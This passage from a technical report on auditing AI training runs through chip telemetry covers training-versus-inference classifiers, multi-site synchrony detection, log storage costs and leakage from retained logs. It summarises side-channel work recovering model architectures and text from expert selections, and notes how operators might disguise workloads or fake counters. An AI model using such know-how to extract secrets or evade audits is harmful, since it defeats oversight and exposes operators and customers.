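Another of their tests suggests that summary figures might not be enough. On an H100, they measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic for 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. They concluded that a classifier needs data on how the readings change over time.

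The false-positive rate matters in a large fleet. Suppose none of the 90,000 chips outside the example run were training. At the rates in the study, the classifier would flag about 9,890 of the run's 10,000 chips in a given 30-second window, but it would also flag about 2,750 of the others, so more than a fifth of the flags would be wrong. Repeating the test would help if the errors were random, but the classifier may misclassify a particular kind of inference job every time. An investigator would do better to look for a group of chips that started and stopped together and that the classifier almost always flags.

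Gargiulo and Kulp had far more detailed readings from their electric-current probe. Their 930 undisguised recordings came from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing training, the most common class, would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

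The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights. It draws less power than the rest of the iteration, and inference has no such step.

When the researchers reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 per cent, although it dipped to 92.1 per cent at an intermediate rate. But the lowest rate was still about 38,000 samples a second, so the result doesn't support replacing the probe with one-second telemetry. The phases of an iteration differed most clearly in signals below 200 cycles per second. By the two-readings rule, a few hundred samples a second might capture much of that difference, but nobody has tested this.

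Deliberate disguise lowered detection in some of the tests in both studies.

Neither study covered ordinary customer traffic, which occupies most of the example operator's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover models reading text but not generating it, and Rahman and Tajdari list inference for many simultaneous users among the gaps in their data. The false-positive rate for customer traffic could be higher or lower than 3.06 per cent.

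### Separate jobs or one run

A developer can spread a large run over several sites that work at the same time. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for electricity grid operators to notice this. The method takes one-second power readings from each site and subtracts that site's average over the previous 30 seconds, which removes slow changes such as cooling. It then calculates how much of the remaining variation across the sites follows a single shared pattern.

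The resulting index is 1/N when the N sites vary independently and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the index is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. For three sites with a correlation of 0.7, that gives 0.8, compared with 0.33 for independent sites. The same calculation gives each site's share of the common pattern, so an investigator could see which sites took part. Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with three AI data centres.

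Similar patterns can still come from different runs. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) points out that a single campus may run many nearly identical jobs, such as copies of a training run or large numbers of fine-tunes (short runs that adjust an existing model), which all produce the same power pattern. An investigator should therefore check whether the rises and falls happen at the same instant, since separate copies would normally drift out of sync. Even simultaneous changes may not prove that the activity is a single run, since a shared power limit might synchronize separate jobs, a possibility the paper also examines.

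A developer can also divide a run into stages. Hourly bins may show that 10,000 chips finished one job and began another soon afterwards, but the second job might continue training the first job's model or start a new one. Usage readings don't record whether the second job started from the first job's weights, however narrow the bins are. To find out, an investigator would need hashes of the weights, as in Shavit's scheme, or the receipts that Petrie and Aarne propose.

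### What averaging removes

Records from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster, illustrate how much detail averaging can remove. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) report that its operators recorded the power draw of each NVIDIA V100 chip every tenth of a second while the chip had a job. In *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026) averaged the readings from its 448 chips into one-minute bins, each replacing 600 readings per chip.

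The chips drew 31.2 kW on average. The highest one-minute figure was 66.1 kW, and the largest change over five minutes was 28.3 kW. If the power had jumped by 28.3 kW for five minutes and then dropped back, the hourly average would have risen by 2.4 kW and the daily average by only 0.1 kW, too little for anyone to notice.

Averaging power readings doesn't change the total energy. An investigator who multiplies each average by the length of its bin gets the same total from daily bins as from one-second bins, so a roll-up doesn't change estimates of computation based on energy.

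Even when the bins are narrow enough to show a change in power, the cause of that change may be unclear. Yao and colleagues found that changes in the number of chips assigned to jobs explained only 31 per cent of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from changes within running jobs. An investigator who treated every jump as the start or end of a job would often be wrong.

The records also had faults that would matter more in an audit than in a demand forecast. The chips' timestamps were in US Eastern time and the scheduler's were in UTC, so the two were five hours apart in winter and four in summer. Yao and colleagues found the gap by matching job start and end times, which they could not have done without the scheduler log.

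The data also had no readings for chips without a job, so the researchers had to assume that an idle chip drew 40 watts. In an audit, a missing entry could mean either an idle chip or a deleted record. A usage history should therefore contain an entry for every bin, even when the chip was idle.

An operator can keep a histogram of readings for each period, which preserves more detail than an average without storing every reading. Samsi and colleagues note that Google's public cluster records include histograms of processor use for each five-minute period, based on samples taken once a second. A histogram of a chip's power would show how much time the chip spent at each level but not in what order, so a chip that alternated between high and low power every two seconds would look the same as one that switched once.

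### Rebuilding the example run

Suppose that investigators suspect the 90-day run in the running example, and that the operator's histories are complete and honest. The 10,000 chips served customers until 14:20 on 3 March, trained a model until 14:20 on 1 June, and then returned to serving customers. The run stopped 60 times, for ten minutes each time, and an iteration took four seconds. For each bin, the history gives every chip's average power and active time. (These details are invented for illustration.)

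With daily bins, the investigators can measure a rise in power on 3 March and a fall on 1 June. If 100 unrelated chips also changed jobs on both dates, the investigators would count 10,100 chips instead of 10,000, an error of 1 per cent. Assuming 40 per cent utilisation, they can then estimate total compute at about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That assumption causes much more error than the width of the bins. Perlmutter's records would be more useful because they include the fraction of time each type of arithmetic unit is active. Cankur and colleagues multiply this fraction by the unit's peak rate to estimate its FLOP per second. The calculation works equally well on daily averages.

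The investigators can't infer from daily bins that the chips did a single job. Ten separate jobs of 1,000 chips each, begun and ended on the same days, would look much the same, and each would total about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The stoppages could show whether it was one job or several, but a ten-minute stoppage reduces a day's active time by only 0.7 per cent and could easily go unnoticed among normal variations.

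Hourly bins make the stoppages visible because each one takes a sixth off the active time for that hour, or less from each of two hours if it crosses the boundary. Investigators can see that all 10,000 chips lost time together on about 60 occasions. Ten independent jobs would have stopped at different times, so if investigators can rule out power cuts and maintenance, they can infer that the chips depended on one another. Hourly bins also give more exact start and end times. If the 100 unrelated chips changed jobs at random times of day, probably none of them would match both the run's start hour and its end hour.

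The investigators still have little evidence of training. A steady load day and night would be unusual for a chatbot, but an operator could produce one by running inference on a large collection of stored documents.

In five-minute bins, each stoppage fills at least one whole entry, and investigators can time its start and end to within five minutes. This helps them follow changes in the group. If eight chips drop out at 02:10 and eight others join when work resumes at 02:20, the new chips probably replaced those in a failed server. With hourly bins, any chip whose load changed between 02:00 and 03:00 could be a replacement.

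The operator might claim that it ran 61 short jobs instead of one run with 60 interruptions. Investigators can answer that nearly the same set of chips resumed work together each time, usually within minutes. This makes the claim less plausible but doesn't disprove it. Readings at this interval are too far apart to show the timing of iterations, and they may not show regular checkpoints either. Detecting a pattern that repeats every eight minutes requires a reading at least every four minutes.

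With one-second bins, each chip's history grows from about 26,000 entries to 7.8 million, and the investigators can measure the power rising and falling every four seconds. If the history also includes the other counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, a classifier like theirs can test whether the group was training. The investigators can also check whether all 10,000 chips dipped at the same moment, but only if the chips' clocks agree to well within a second. This history would also give a rival a more detailed view of the operator's work.

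Even the one-second history doesn't identify the model or its training data, establish the exact FLOP count, or show whether the run started from scratch or continued from an earlier model.

But investigators wouldn't need one-second data for all 90 days. Hourly bins for the whole run would show its dates and which group of chips it used. A few half-minute samples of one-second data from each week could provide the evidence of training. The samples would have to be taken at random times, as with Shavit's weight snapshots.

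### How far the tests are from a real investigation

Nobody appears to have used stored chip histories to reconstruct a frontier training run, one that produces a model among the most capable of its time. The closest published work, *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), describes a system that uses network records to diagnose slow jobs on a large cloud platform whose managers can't see how customers use the chips they rent. The platform's network switches record which chips exchange data, when, and how much.

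The system works in stages:

1. It links every pair of chips that exchange data, since chips in different training jobs don't communicate with each other.
2. It merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, because the switches can't see traffic inside a server.
3. It uses the gaps between bursts of traffic to divide each job into iterations and build a timeline for each chip.

One minute of network records was enough to identify every job in the tests correctly, and the timelines were accurate to within 0.3 per cent. These records seem to show which chips worked together much more directly than power use does. But the system analyses jobs while they run, on a platform whose customers were not trying to hide anything. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on old records in a dispute.

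The experiments on chip readings were also very small by comparison. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger jobs to remain easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much, but they haven't tested this on more than one server.

An investigator would also have to decide whether to trust the counters. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no sealed logging. An outside power meter offers a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari connected a smart plug to a desktop computer and compared its readings with the chip's own power counter. For ordinary workloads, the plug's reading rose by about 0.97 watts for each extra watt the chip reported. An operator that faked low readings for 10,000 chips would have to explain why the building's electricity meter showed higher power use. With 100,000 chips behind the same meter, false readings from a few hundred would be much harder to detect.

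## Calculating how much storage each record needs

Storage usually doesn't limit how long an operator can keep a one-second history, even though it has 300 times as many entries as a five-minute one. A year of one-second telemetry from all 100,000 chips in the running example would fit on five large hard drives. Weight snapshots and continuous recordings of electric current take up far more space.

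The size of a record follows from one formula:

bytes = chips × signals × readings per second × bytes per reading × seconds ÷ compression ratio

A signal is one measured quantity, such as power draw. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so it equals 1 for uncompressed data. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second. At 4 bytes per reading, one day of these readings takes up 100,000 × 9 × 1 × 4 × 86,400 bytes, or 311 GB.

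| Record for 100,000 chips, uncompressed | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-byte total per chip per day | 0.8 MB | 0.3 GB |
| One 8-byte total per chip per hour | 19 MB | 7 GB |
| Nine 4-byte signals, once a second | 311 GB | 114 TB |
| Full copies of 80 GB memory, 0.1 per chip per day | 800 TB | 292 PB |
| 32-byte hashes of those copies | 0.3 MB | 0.1 GB |
| Electric current, 10 million 2-byte samples a second | 173 PB | 63,000 PB |

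(A petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 terabytes.)

Eight bytes are enough for a compute total only if the counter uses a large enough unit. The largest whole number that fits in 8 bytes is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would pass it in about five hours if the counter recorded every FLOP. At the same speed, a counter that goes up by one for every million FLOP would last more than 500 years.

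The figure for electric current assumes that the probe records continuously, which produces 1.7 TB per chip per day. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings lasted five seconds and took 100 MB each, so one such recording per chip per day would need 10 TB for the whole cluster. Slower sampling would also reduce storage. If a few hundred samples a second turned out to be enough to recognise training, recording continuously at 400 samples a second would take 6.9 TB a day for the whole cluster.

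The snapshot figure is an upper limit. At the rate Shavit assumes, the cluster takes 10,000 snapshots a day, but the firmware copies only the part of the memory that holds weights. Many snapshots would also be duplicates, because a model's weights don't change while it serves customers. The operator could keep one copy of each part of each model and still produce the data behind every hash. Weights change constantly on the 10,000 chips in the training run, so those chips would add as much as 80 TB of new data a day.

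The operator also has to store checkpoints for its training transcripts. If each checkpoint took 2 TB and the operator saved one an hour for 90 days, the example run would produce 4.3 PB of checkpoints. More frequent checkpoints take more space but shorten the stretch of training that inspectors have to rerun between checkpoints. Shavit expects the cost of storing them to grow in proportion to the operator's total computation.

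### How compression works on telemetry

Successive readings from a chip are often similar, so a program can save space by storing the changes between them. Suppose a chip's power draw over eight seconds is 612, 613, 613, 611, 612, 612, 614 and 613 watts. At 4 bytes, or 32 bits, per reading, these numbers take 256 bits. The program instead stores the first reading in full, followed by the changes:

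+1, 0, −2, +1, 0, +2, −1

Three bits can represent eight values, enough for any whole number from −4 to +3. The seven changes therefore take 21 bits, and the whole series takes 53, a compression ratio of 4.8. In a longer series, the first reading takes up a smaller share of the total, and the ratio approaches 32 ÷ 3, or 10.7. Adding the changes to the first reading in order recovers every reading exactly.

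Timestamps compress even better. An hour of one-second readings has 3,600 timestamps, which take 28,800 bytes at 8 bytes each. If the readings are evenly spaced, the program can store only the start time, the interval and the number of readings, which take about 16 bytes.

How well a log compresses depends on what the chip is doing. An idle chip may report the same power for an hour, which the program can store as one value and a count. In a training run with a four-second iteration, power might jump by 400 watts every two seconds. Changes of that size need 10 bits each, so the compression ratio falls to about 3, although software that looks for repeating patterns could compress the log further.

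The file's layout also affects its size. Giving every reading its own row and 8-byte timestamp triples the cluster's telemetry to 933 GB a day before compression. Putting all nine readings from the same second in one row, with one timestamp, reduces that to 380 GB.

### Measurements from working clusters

Several research centres have published the size of their telemetry archives, and these figures can be used to check the formula. The largest of the three archives in the table below comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States with 27,756 NVIDIA V100 chips. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) describes the data, which were collected throughout 2020 at a rate of 460,000 power and temperature readings a second.

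The paper gives two sizes for the compressed data, a stream of 1 MB per second and an archive of 8.5 TB for the year. But 1 MB per second adds up to about 32 TB in a year, nearly four times the size of the archive, and the paper does not explain the difference. The software may have compressed the data again before archiving them. The 8.5 TB figure is the better guide to retention because it is the size of the files on disk.

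By that figure, each reading took about 0.6 bytes, a compression ratio of about 7 if an uncompressed reading takes 4 bytes. At the same ratio, the example cluster's nine signals would need 17 TB a year instead of 114 TB. That may be optimistic, because temperature changes slowly, while counters for processor use and data traffic can jump from one second to the next.

In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) logged 756 NVIDIA chips at a university once a second for 31 days, which produced 162 GB of data. That is 6.9 MB per chip per day, or about 80 bytes per chip per second. They recorded more than 20 fields, including the names of the server and the job.

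The logging program used less than 0.05 per cent of a server's processor time. Each server produced 20 to 100 MB of compressed logs a day and had more than 5 TB of local disk. At 100 MB a day, the logs would take about 137 years to fill 5 TB.

The third archive covers a year on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory with 560 servers of four NVIDIA A100 chips each. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports 800 GB of readings taken every five seconds.

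| Archive | Chips | Time between readings | Size | At the same rate for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | 27,756 | 1 second | 8.5 TB in a year | 31 TB a year |
| Polaris | 2,240 | 5 seconds | 0.8 TB in a year | 36 TB a year |
| University cluster | 756 | 1 second | 0.16 TB in 31 days | 252 TB a year |

The formula's 114 TB falls within this range. The university logs take eight times as much space per chip as Summit's, although both contain one reading per second, so the choice of fields and file format can matter as much as the sampling rate. None of the three totals would be hard to store, since even the largest, 252 TB, would fit on eleven 24 TB drives.

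Summaries and job records are smaller still. Cornelius and colleagues reduced Polaris's readings from 800 GB to 48 GB by replacing them with statistics for each job, such as the mean and maximum power. Summit's scheduler log for 2020, with the start time, end time and number of servers for every job, took only 285 MB. A longer version that listed each job's servers took 14 GB. Deleting such a log would save almost no space.

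Oak Ridge already keeps larger volumes than the example cluster would produce. *Navigating Exascale Operational Data Analytics* (Shin, Osborne and colleagues) reports about 537 GB a day of power and temperature data from Frontier, Summit's successor. Under Oak Ridge's retention plan, raw data arriving at about 1 TB a day can stay for one week in a searchable database, five years in slower disk storage and indefinitely on tape. The five-year store uses Parquet, a compressed file format that groups each signal's readings together, so similar numbers are next to each other. The database period is short because the staff found little use for unprocessed readings there.

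### Space on the chip

Protected memory on the chip, which the operator can't alter, is much scarcer than disk space. An H100's 80 GB of main memory can't replace it, because workloads use that memory and its contents disappear when the power goes off.

Suppose, for illustration, that a designer sets aside 1 MB of protected flash memory on each chip. That could hold 14 years of hourly totals or several centuries of hashes at Shavit's rate, but less than eight hours of uncompressed one-second telemetry or a twentieth of a second of the current probe's output.

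A separate logging device would have more room. Petrie and Aarne consider putting their guarantee processor in the network card, in the controller that manages the server, or in a spare PCIe slot. Some of NVIDIA's server trays have eight drive slots, some of which may be empty. A logging device in one of these slots with 1 TB of its own flash memory could store a century of uncompressed telemetry from eight chips.

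Keeping the bulky data on the operator's disks and only a hash on the chip, as Shavit proposes for weights, would require less on-chip storage. A 32-byte hash of each day's telemetry would take up 12 KB per chip per year, so 1 MB would last more than 80 years. With hourly hashes, it would last three and a half years. The hash would expose any later change to the telemetry, but it could not restore a file the operator had deleted.

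### Copies, indexes and signatures

A usable archive takes up more space than the readings alone. Drives fail, so an operator would normally keep several copies. The archive also needs an index, which software uses to find the readings for a particular chip and hour. Without an index, a program reading 200 MB a second would need more than six days to search a year of the example cluster's telemetry.

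Digital signatures, which prove who produced a record, can take up more space than the record itself. A common type is 64 bytes long. If every chip signed its readings every second, the signatures would add 553 GB a day to 311 GB of telemetry. If each chip signed one file an hour, they would add only 0.15 GB a day. With hourly signing, however, an operator might alter readings before the chip signs them, unless the chip holds them in protected memory until then. An hour of the nine signals takes up 130 KB, which would fit in the 1 MB from the earlier example.

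Copying also adds network traffic. *STREAM* (Adamson, Osborne and colleagues) describes the system that collects telemetry from Oak Ridge's supercomputers. The system takes in 72 MB of new data a second, but its total traffic is 300 MB a second because its servers also copy data to one another and send it to users. The example cluster would produce 3.6 MB of telemetry a second. Even if copying and reading multiplied that by four, the traffic would use about an eighth of a one-gigabit link.

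Some of the data in Oak Ridge's system are in a compact format that programs can read only with a separate description of the fields. These descriptions take up very little space, but an operator would have to keep them, along with a note of each signal's units, for as long as it keeps the data.

### What the storage would cost in 2026

Storage has become much more expensive since 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* reports that the increase came after September 2025 and that a 24 TB drive reached $500, or about $21 per terabyte. By September 2026, an 8 TB hard drive cost roughly $400, or $50 per terabyte, according to Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026). Solid-state drives, which are faster, cost about $200 per terabyte. PC Server and Parts, which sells drives, gives $24 to $31 per terabyte for reconditioned ones in *Hard drive shortage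 2026*.

The estimates below use $50 per terabyte, the highest of the hard-drive prices. They assume three copies of everything, plus a third more disk space for indexes, signatures and free space. Each terabyte of records therefore needs 4 TB of disk, which costs $200. Servers, electricity, staff and replacement drives would cost extra.

| Record for 100,000 chips, uncompressed | Drives for 30 days of records | Drives for one year | Drives for ten years |
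|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly totals | $0.12 | $1.40 | $14 |
| Nine signals, once a second | $1,900 | $23,000 | $230,000 |
| Current, 400 samples a second | $41,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Full memory copies, 0.1 per chip per day | $4.8 million | $58 million | $580 million |
| Current, 10 million samples a second | $1 billion | $13 billion | $130 billion |

Whether an operator can afford these sums depends on the cost of the cluster. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a 1 to 2 per cent increase in data-centre costs for their design, and perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it. At $30,000 per chip, the example cluster's chips cost $3 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $30 million.

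Storing a single day of continuous current recordings at the full sampling rate would take $35 million of drives, which is already over the limit. Local disks would not help much, because a server with eight chips would produce nearly 14 TB a day and fill a 5 TB disk like those in the university's servers in under nine hours. An operator would have to delete these recordings within hours or, more sensibly, record only short samples.

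Storage costs matter more for weight snapshots. Drives for full memory copies from the whole cluster would cost $30 million after about six months. If the operator removed duplicates and kept only the 80 TB a day from the training run, a year's snapshots would need about $5.8 million of drives. It could also keep fewer copies, since inspectors check only a sample of chips, but an honest operator that lost a snapshot would then have no way to explain the hash. If each server kept a single copy on its own 5 TB disk, the disk would have room for 78 days of even full memory copies. Storage costs are therefore a good reason to delete snapshots within months, after inspectors have had a chance to request them, but they don't require deletion within days.

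Drives to store one-second telemetry cost about 23 cents per chip for each year of records. The cost per chip doesn't depend on the operator's size, because the number of readings grows in proportion to the number of chips. If drive prices rose tenfold, storing ten years of telemetry would still cost less than 0.1 per cent of the price of the chips.

Making old telemetry usable probably costs more than storing it. To match a year of Polaris readings to jobs, Cornelius and colleagues had to split the work among many processors and save their progress a month at a time. Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that finding, cleaning and converting data takes 50 to 80 per cent of the effort in this kind of research. But an operator can put off most of that work until an investigator asks a question, and may never have to do it. The price of storage alone is therefore not a good enough reason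 to delete one-second telemetry after a month.

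## Assessing what retained logs reveal about models, customers and plans

Storing one-second telemetry is cheap, so the stronger reason to delete it is what outsiders could learn from it. A rival might get the records from a departing employee, a foreign state might break into the archive, and a litigant might persuade a court to order disclosure. Experiments have measured how much an outsider can learn from several very detailed signals. The examples below for totals and hourly histories are instead inferred from what such records contain.

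### Fleet size, efficiency and the scale of a run

Suppose a rival obtains only the example operator's total for one year, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100-class chip running at its peak rate all year performs about 3.2 × 10²² FLOP, so the operator must have at least 40,000 of them. At 40 per cent utilisation, it has about 100,000. Monthly totals would also show growth. If they rose by half within six months, the operator either bought many more chips or kept its existing ones busier.

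An operator's total FLOP and total active chip-hours can together reveal how efficiently it uses its chips. In the example run, the chips performed 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.6 million active chip-hours. At their peak rate they could have performed 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so their utilisation was 40 per cent. A rival with 30 per cent utilisation that saw both totals would learn that the operator does the same work in a quarter fewer chip-hours. If the operator keeps both totals for ten years, they form a record of its efficiency over that period.

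The compute total for a single training run can help a rival estimate the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token, or chunk of text, in the training data. For a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens is therefore about 5.2 × 10²⁴. If the rival guesses from the model's speed and price that it has 200 billion parameters, it can estimate that the training data contained about 26 trillion tokens.

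Some of this is often public, because companies announce large chip purchases and analysts estimate the rest. A leaked total replaces the estimate with a measurement. A foreign state might want totals for each site to see where a country's computing capacity is growing. Investors suing a company for exaggerating demand might also want the totals.

### Launches, failures and customer demand

Hourly histories also reveal dates. In the example, 10,000 chips finish training on 1 June and go back to serving customers. A rival that saw the history that week would know the run had ended and could expect a new model. If the archive also covered three earlier runs, whose models came out 70, 75 and 80 days after training ended, the rival could expect the next release in mid-August.

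The same history shows how reliable the cluster is. Sixty stoppages in 90 days is one every 36 hours, a rate that a competitor could compare with its own. A run that stopped after three weeks and never resumed would look like a failure, although the operator might only have moved it to other chips.

Logs from chips that run inference can reveal customer demand. A load that peaks on weekday mornings in Frankfurt and drops at weekends suggests European business customers. Histories for individual customers are more sensitive because they could hint at a coming product. A start-up's use might triple in the month before it announces one, for example. Some cloud providers also develop AI models, so the company that holds the log may be the customer's competitor.

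The dates may be the most useful part for a litigant. A publisher whose licence to a developer expired on 31 March could use an hourly history to argue that training continued into April. The history could contradict the developer's claim that it finished in March, though it wouldn't show that the publisher's texts were in the training data.

### Model structure

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers, including how many there are, what each one does and how large it is. Companies often keep it secret, but researchers have found several ways to recover it from a chip's behaviour.

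In *InferNet*, Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2026) identified the architectures of neural networks from summaries that did not record the order of events. A chip runs a neural network as a series of small programs called kernels. NVIDIA's profiling tool nvprof can report how many times each kernel ran and how long it took. The researchers collected these reports for 90 standard architectures, with each report covering ten uses of a model. In their main test, on 60 of the architectures, the best classifier identified every one correctly using only three of the figures in the report. It also recognised models after the researchers had changed the final layer or removed half of the network. When they trained it on one type of chip and tested it on another, the best accuracy was about 75 per cent.

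A roll-up can be coarse in time and still reveal a lot about a model. Chips use different kernels for different types and sizes of layer, so averaging the running times does not remove the most informative part, the kernels' names. An operator that reduced kernel reports to one summary a day could still reveal which architecture it was running.

One-second telemetry contains no kernel names. The most similar data tested in *InferNet* were system readings alone, such as clock speeds, temperature and power, again in summary form. The best classifier for these readings picked the right architecture out of 60 in 61.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.7 per cent for random guessing. It had scored 100 per cent on its training data, and *InferNet* attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the classifier had learned accidental features of the recordings. Overfitting may also explain some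 of the 61.3 per cent, because the training and test reports came from one set of recordings on one type of chip.

All the candidates were also published architectures, most of them small. A thief with a similar classifier might identify which public model a cloud customer was using. To learn about a secret architecture outside the candidate list, the thief would need a method that describes it layer by layer.

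Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, developed such a method using a $3 magnetic sensor a few millimetres from the chip's power cable. The current in the cable changes with the type of calculation, and it drops briefly between steps because the chip has to finish one before starting the next. From a single query, the researchers could infer the type, order and size of the layers, even in a network with 101 of them. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that an attack of this kind recovered the full architectures of 64 networks.

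In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the layer sequences of neural networks from the radio emissions of five consumer chip models. Their method worked from up to six metres away, and also through a wall. None of the 260 architectures they tested had appeared in the training data. The method labelled most of the signal correctly, but the reconstructed layer sequences were less exact. For the 101-layer network, correcting the sequence would have taken edits equal to about a fifth of its length. *Kraken* (2026) goes beyond architecture and infers a model's parameters from electromagnetic emissions.

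These last three results don't apply to one-second logs. Xiao and colleagues note that a 101-layer network can run in about a tenth of a second, so one reading in a one-second log could average ten complete passes through the model. Analysis can't recover the order of the layers from such an average.

These studies do matter for an auditor's own instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe responds to the magnetic field around the chip's power conductors, much as the $3 sensor did. Even the lowest sampling rate they tested was almost four times the rate at which Xiao and colleagues analysed their signals. A stored five-second recording might therefore reveal a good deal about a model's architecture. None of these studies tried to infer the architecture of a large language model spread across many chips, where each probe would pick up only part of the work. Still, an auditor would be wise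 to assume that such recordings contain trade secrets.

### Requests and text

Power readings can also show when people use a model. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) measured the power of an H100 running a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with one request arriving every four seconds on average. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed up while the model wrote its answer, and fell when the answer was complete. Reading the prompt typically uses 80 to 90 per cent of a chip's rated power and writing the answer 40 to 60 per cent, so the two phases look different in the readings.

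Wilkins and colleagues wanted to predict power from requests to help plan data centres. They did not try the reverse, but recovering requests from power seems feasible on a lightly used chip. Someone with power readings taken every second could estimate when each request arrived and how long the answer was. If the model took 10 milliseconds per token, a three-second plateau in power would suggest an answer of about 300 tokens.

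This is much harder on a busy chip. At 20 requests a second, every reading covers many requests starting and finishing, and power stops rising once the chip is fully loaded. The log would show overall demand but not individual requests. The risk is greatest for a customer with its own lightly used chips. If a law firm rented a server for its staff, the log could show which nights they worked late, though not what they asked.

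Recovering the text itself requires a different kind of record. Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct text from lists of which experts had processed each token. It recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in passages 32 tokens long. A simpler decoder that handled one token at a time recovered 63.1 per cent.

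The lists contain enough information for this because so many selections are possible. The model in the experiment, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers and chooses 4 of 32 experts in each. Each layer has 35,960 possible combinations, which can carry about 15 bits of information, so all the layers together can carry at most 363 bits. The real figure is lower because the choices in different layers are related. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate it at no more than 206 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits.

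The experiment started from complete, known lists of expert selections, and the decoder had been trained on the same model's selections for 100 million tokens of known text. Nuriyev and Kulp did not collect the selections from a chip's physical signals, and they have not established how well the method works on long passages or other models. They advise companies to handle lists of expert selections as carefully as the text itself. A retention tier should therefore include these lists only if it could also include customers' prompts.

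A simple calculation suggests that one-second telemetry can't hold the text from a busy chip. Nine 32-bit readings come to 288 bits a second, while recording 1,000 tokens a second would take up to 17,600 bits. Even text predictable enough to need only a tenth of that wouldn't fit. The argument is weaker for a chip that processes a few tokens a second, but the readings could reveal that text only if they varied with the words. Maia and colleagues found that their signal followed the type of operation, not the numbers the chip was working on.

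The table sets what each study measured against what a one-second log would contain.

| Study | Signal | Rate | Result | Does it apply to one-second logs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | Kernel names and running times | One summary per ten uses | 100% correct among 60 known architectures | No, the logs lack kernel names |
| Anwar and colleagues | Clock speeds, temperature, power | One summary per ten uses | 61.3% correct among 60 known architectures | Partly, because the readings are similar |
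| Maia and colleagues | Magnetic field at the power cable | Many readings per query | Type, order and size of layers | No, the logs are too slow |
| Xiao and colleagues | Radio emissions | 8 million samples a second, reduced to 10,000 | 97.6% accuracy for layers, 94.0% for their settings | No, the logs are too slow |
| Wilkins and colleagues | Chip power | Four readings a second in their generated traces | Measured power moved with the number of active requests | Probably, on lightly used chips |
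| Nuriyev and Kulp | Expert selections | Every token in 24 layers | 91.2% of tokens recovered | No, the logs lack expert selections |

### Whether the nine counters preserve privacy

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters privacy-preserving because a program can read them without access to the model's weights, training data, settings or code. They argue that this answers the legal and ethical objections to monitoring methods that inspect proprietary information. Gargiulo and Kulp also call telemetry privacy-preserving, in a paper that cites several of the leakage studies above.

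The description is accurate about what the counters record, but a reader can infer a lot about content from a log that contains none. A phone bill, for example, doesn't record what anyone said, but it can show that an executive called a rival firm every evening for a week before resigning.

Rahman and Tajdari's own classifier is an example of such an inference. It uses the counters to tell whether a chip is training a model, which a company might want to hide from a competitor. Absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed might also help an outsider tell models apart. The classifier's second stage, which separates training from inference, uses only patterns over time and not these levels, partly to avoid overfitting to the specific models and chips in the researchers' data. Overfitting to specific models would be a danger only if the levels differed from one model to another.

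Memory use is probably the most informative level. Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab, Karimzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management*, trained thousands of small synthetic models and tried to predict each one's memory use from its architecture. Their software chose the right memory range for up to 97 per cent of the simplest networks and for 82 to 87 per cent of more complex types. Inferring the architecture from memory use is harder, because memory use rises in steps and many different models share the same step. The same job can also use different amounts of memory on different chips. A reader of the log could therefore rule out many model sizes but could rarely identify the exact one. Processor utilisation was much harder to predict from a model's design, which suggests it may also be a poorer guide to that design.

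Rahman and Tajdari did not test what else their counters reveal, so their claim should be narrower. One-second counters do not record content, and they are very unlikely to expose weights or the text from a busy chip. But they reveal the type, timing and scale of the work, and they may help someone recognise a known model or follow a single user's activity. An operator might accept these risks if the logs are kept for a month but not if they are kept for ten years.

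### Personal data and trade secrets

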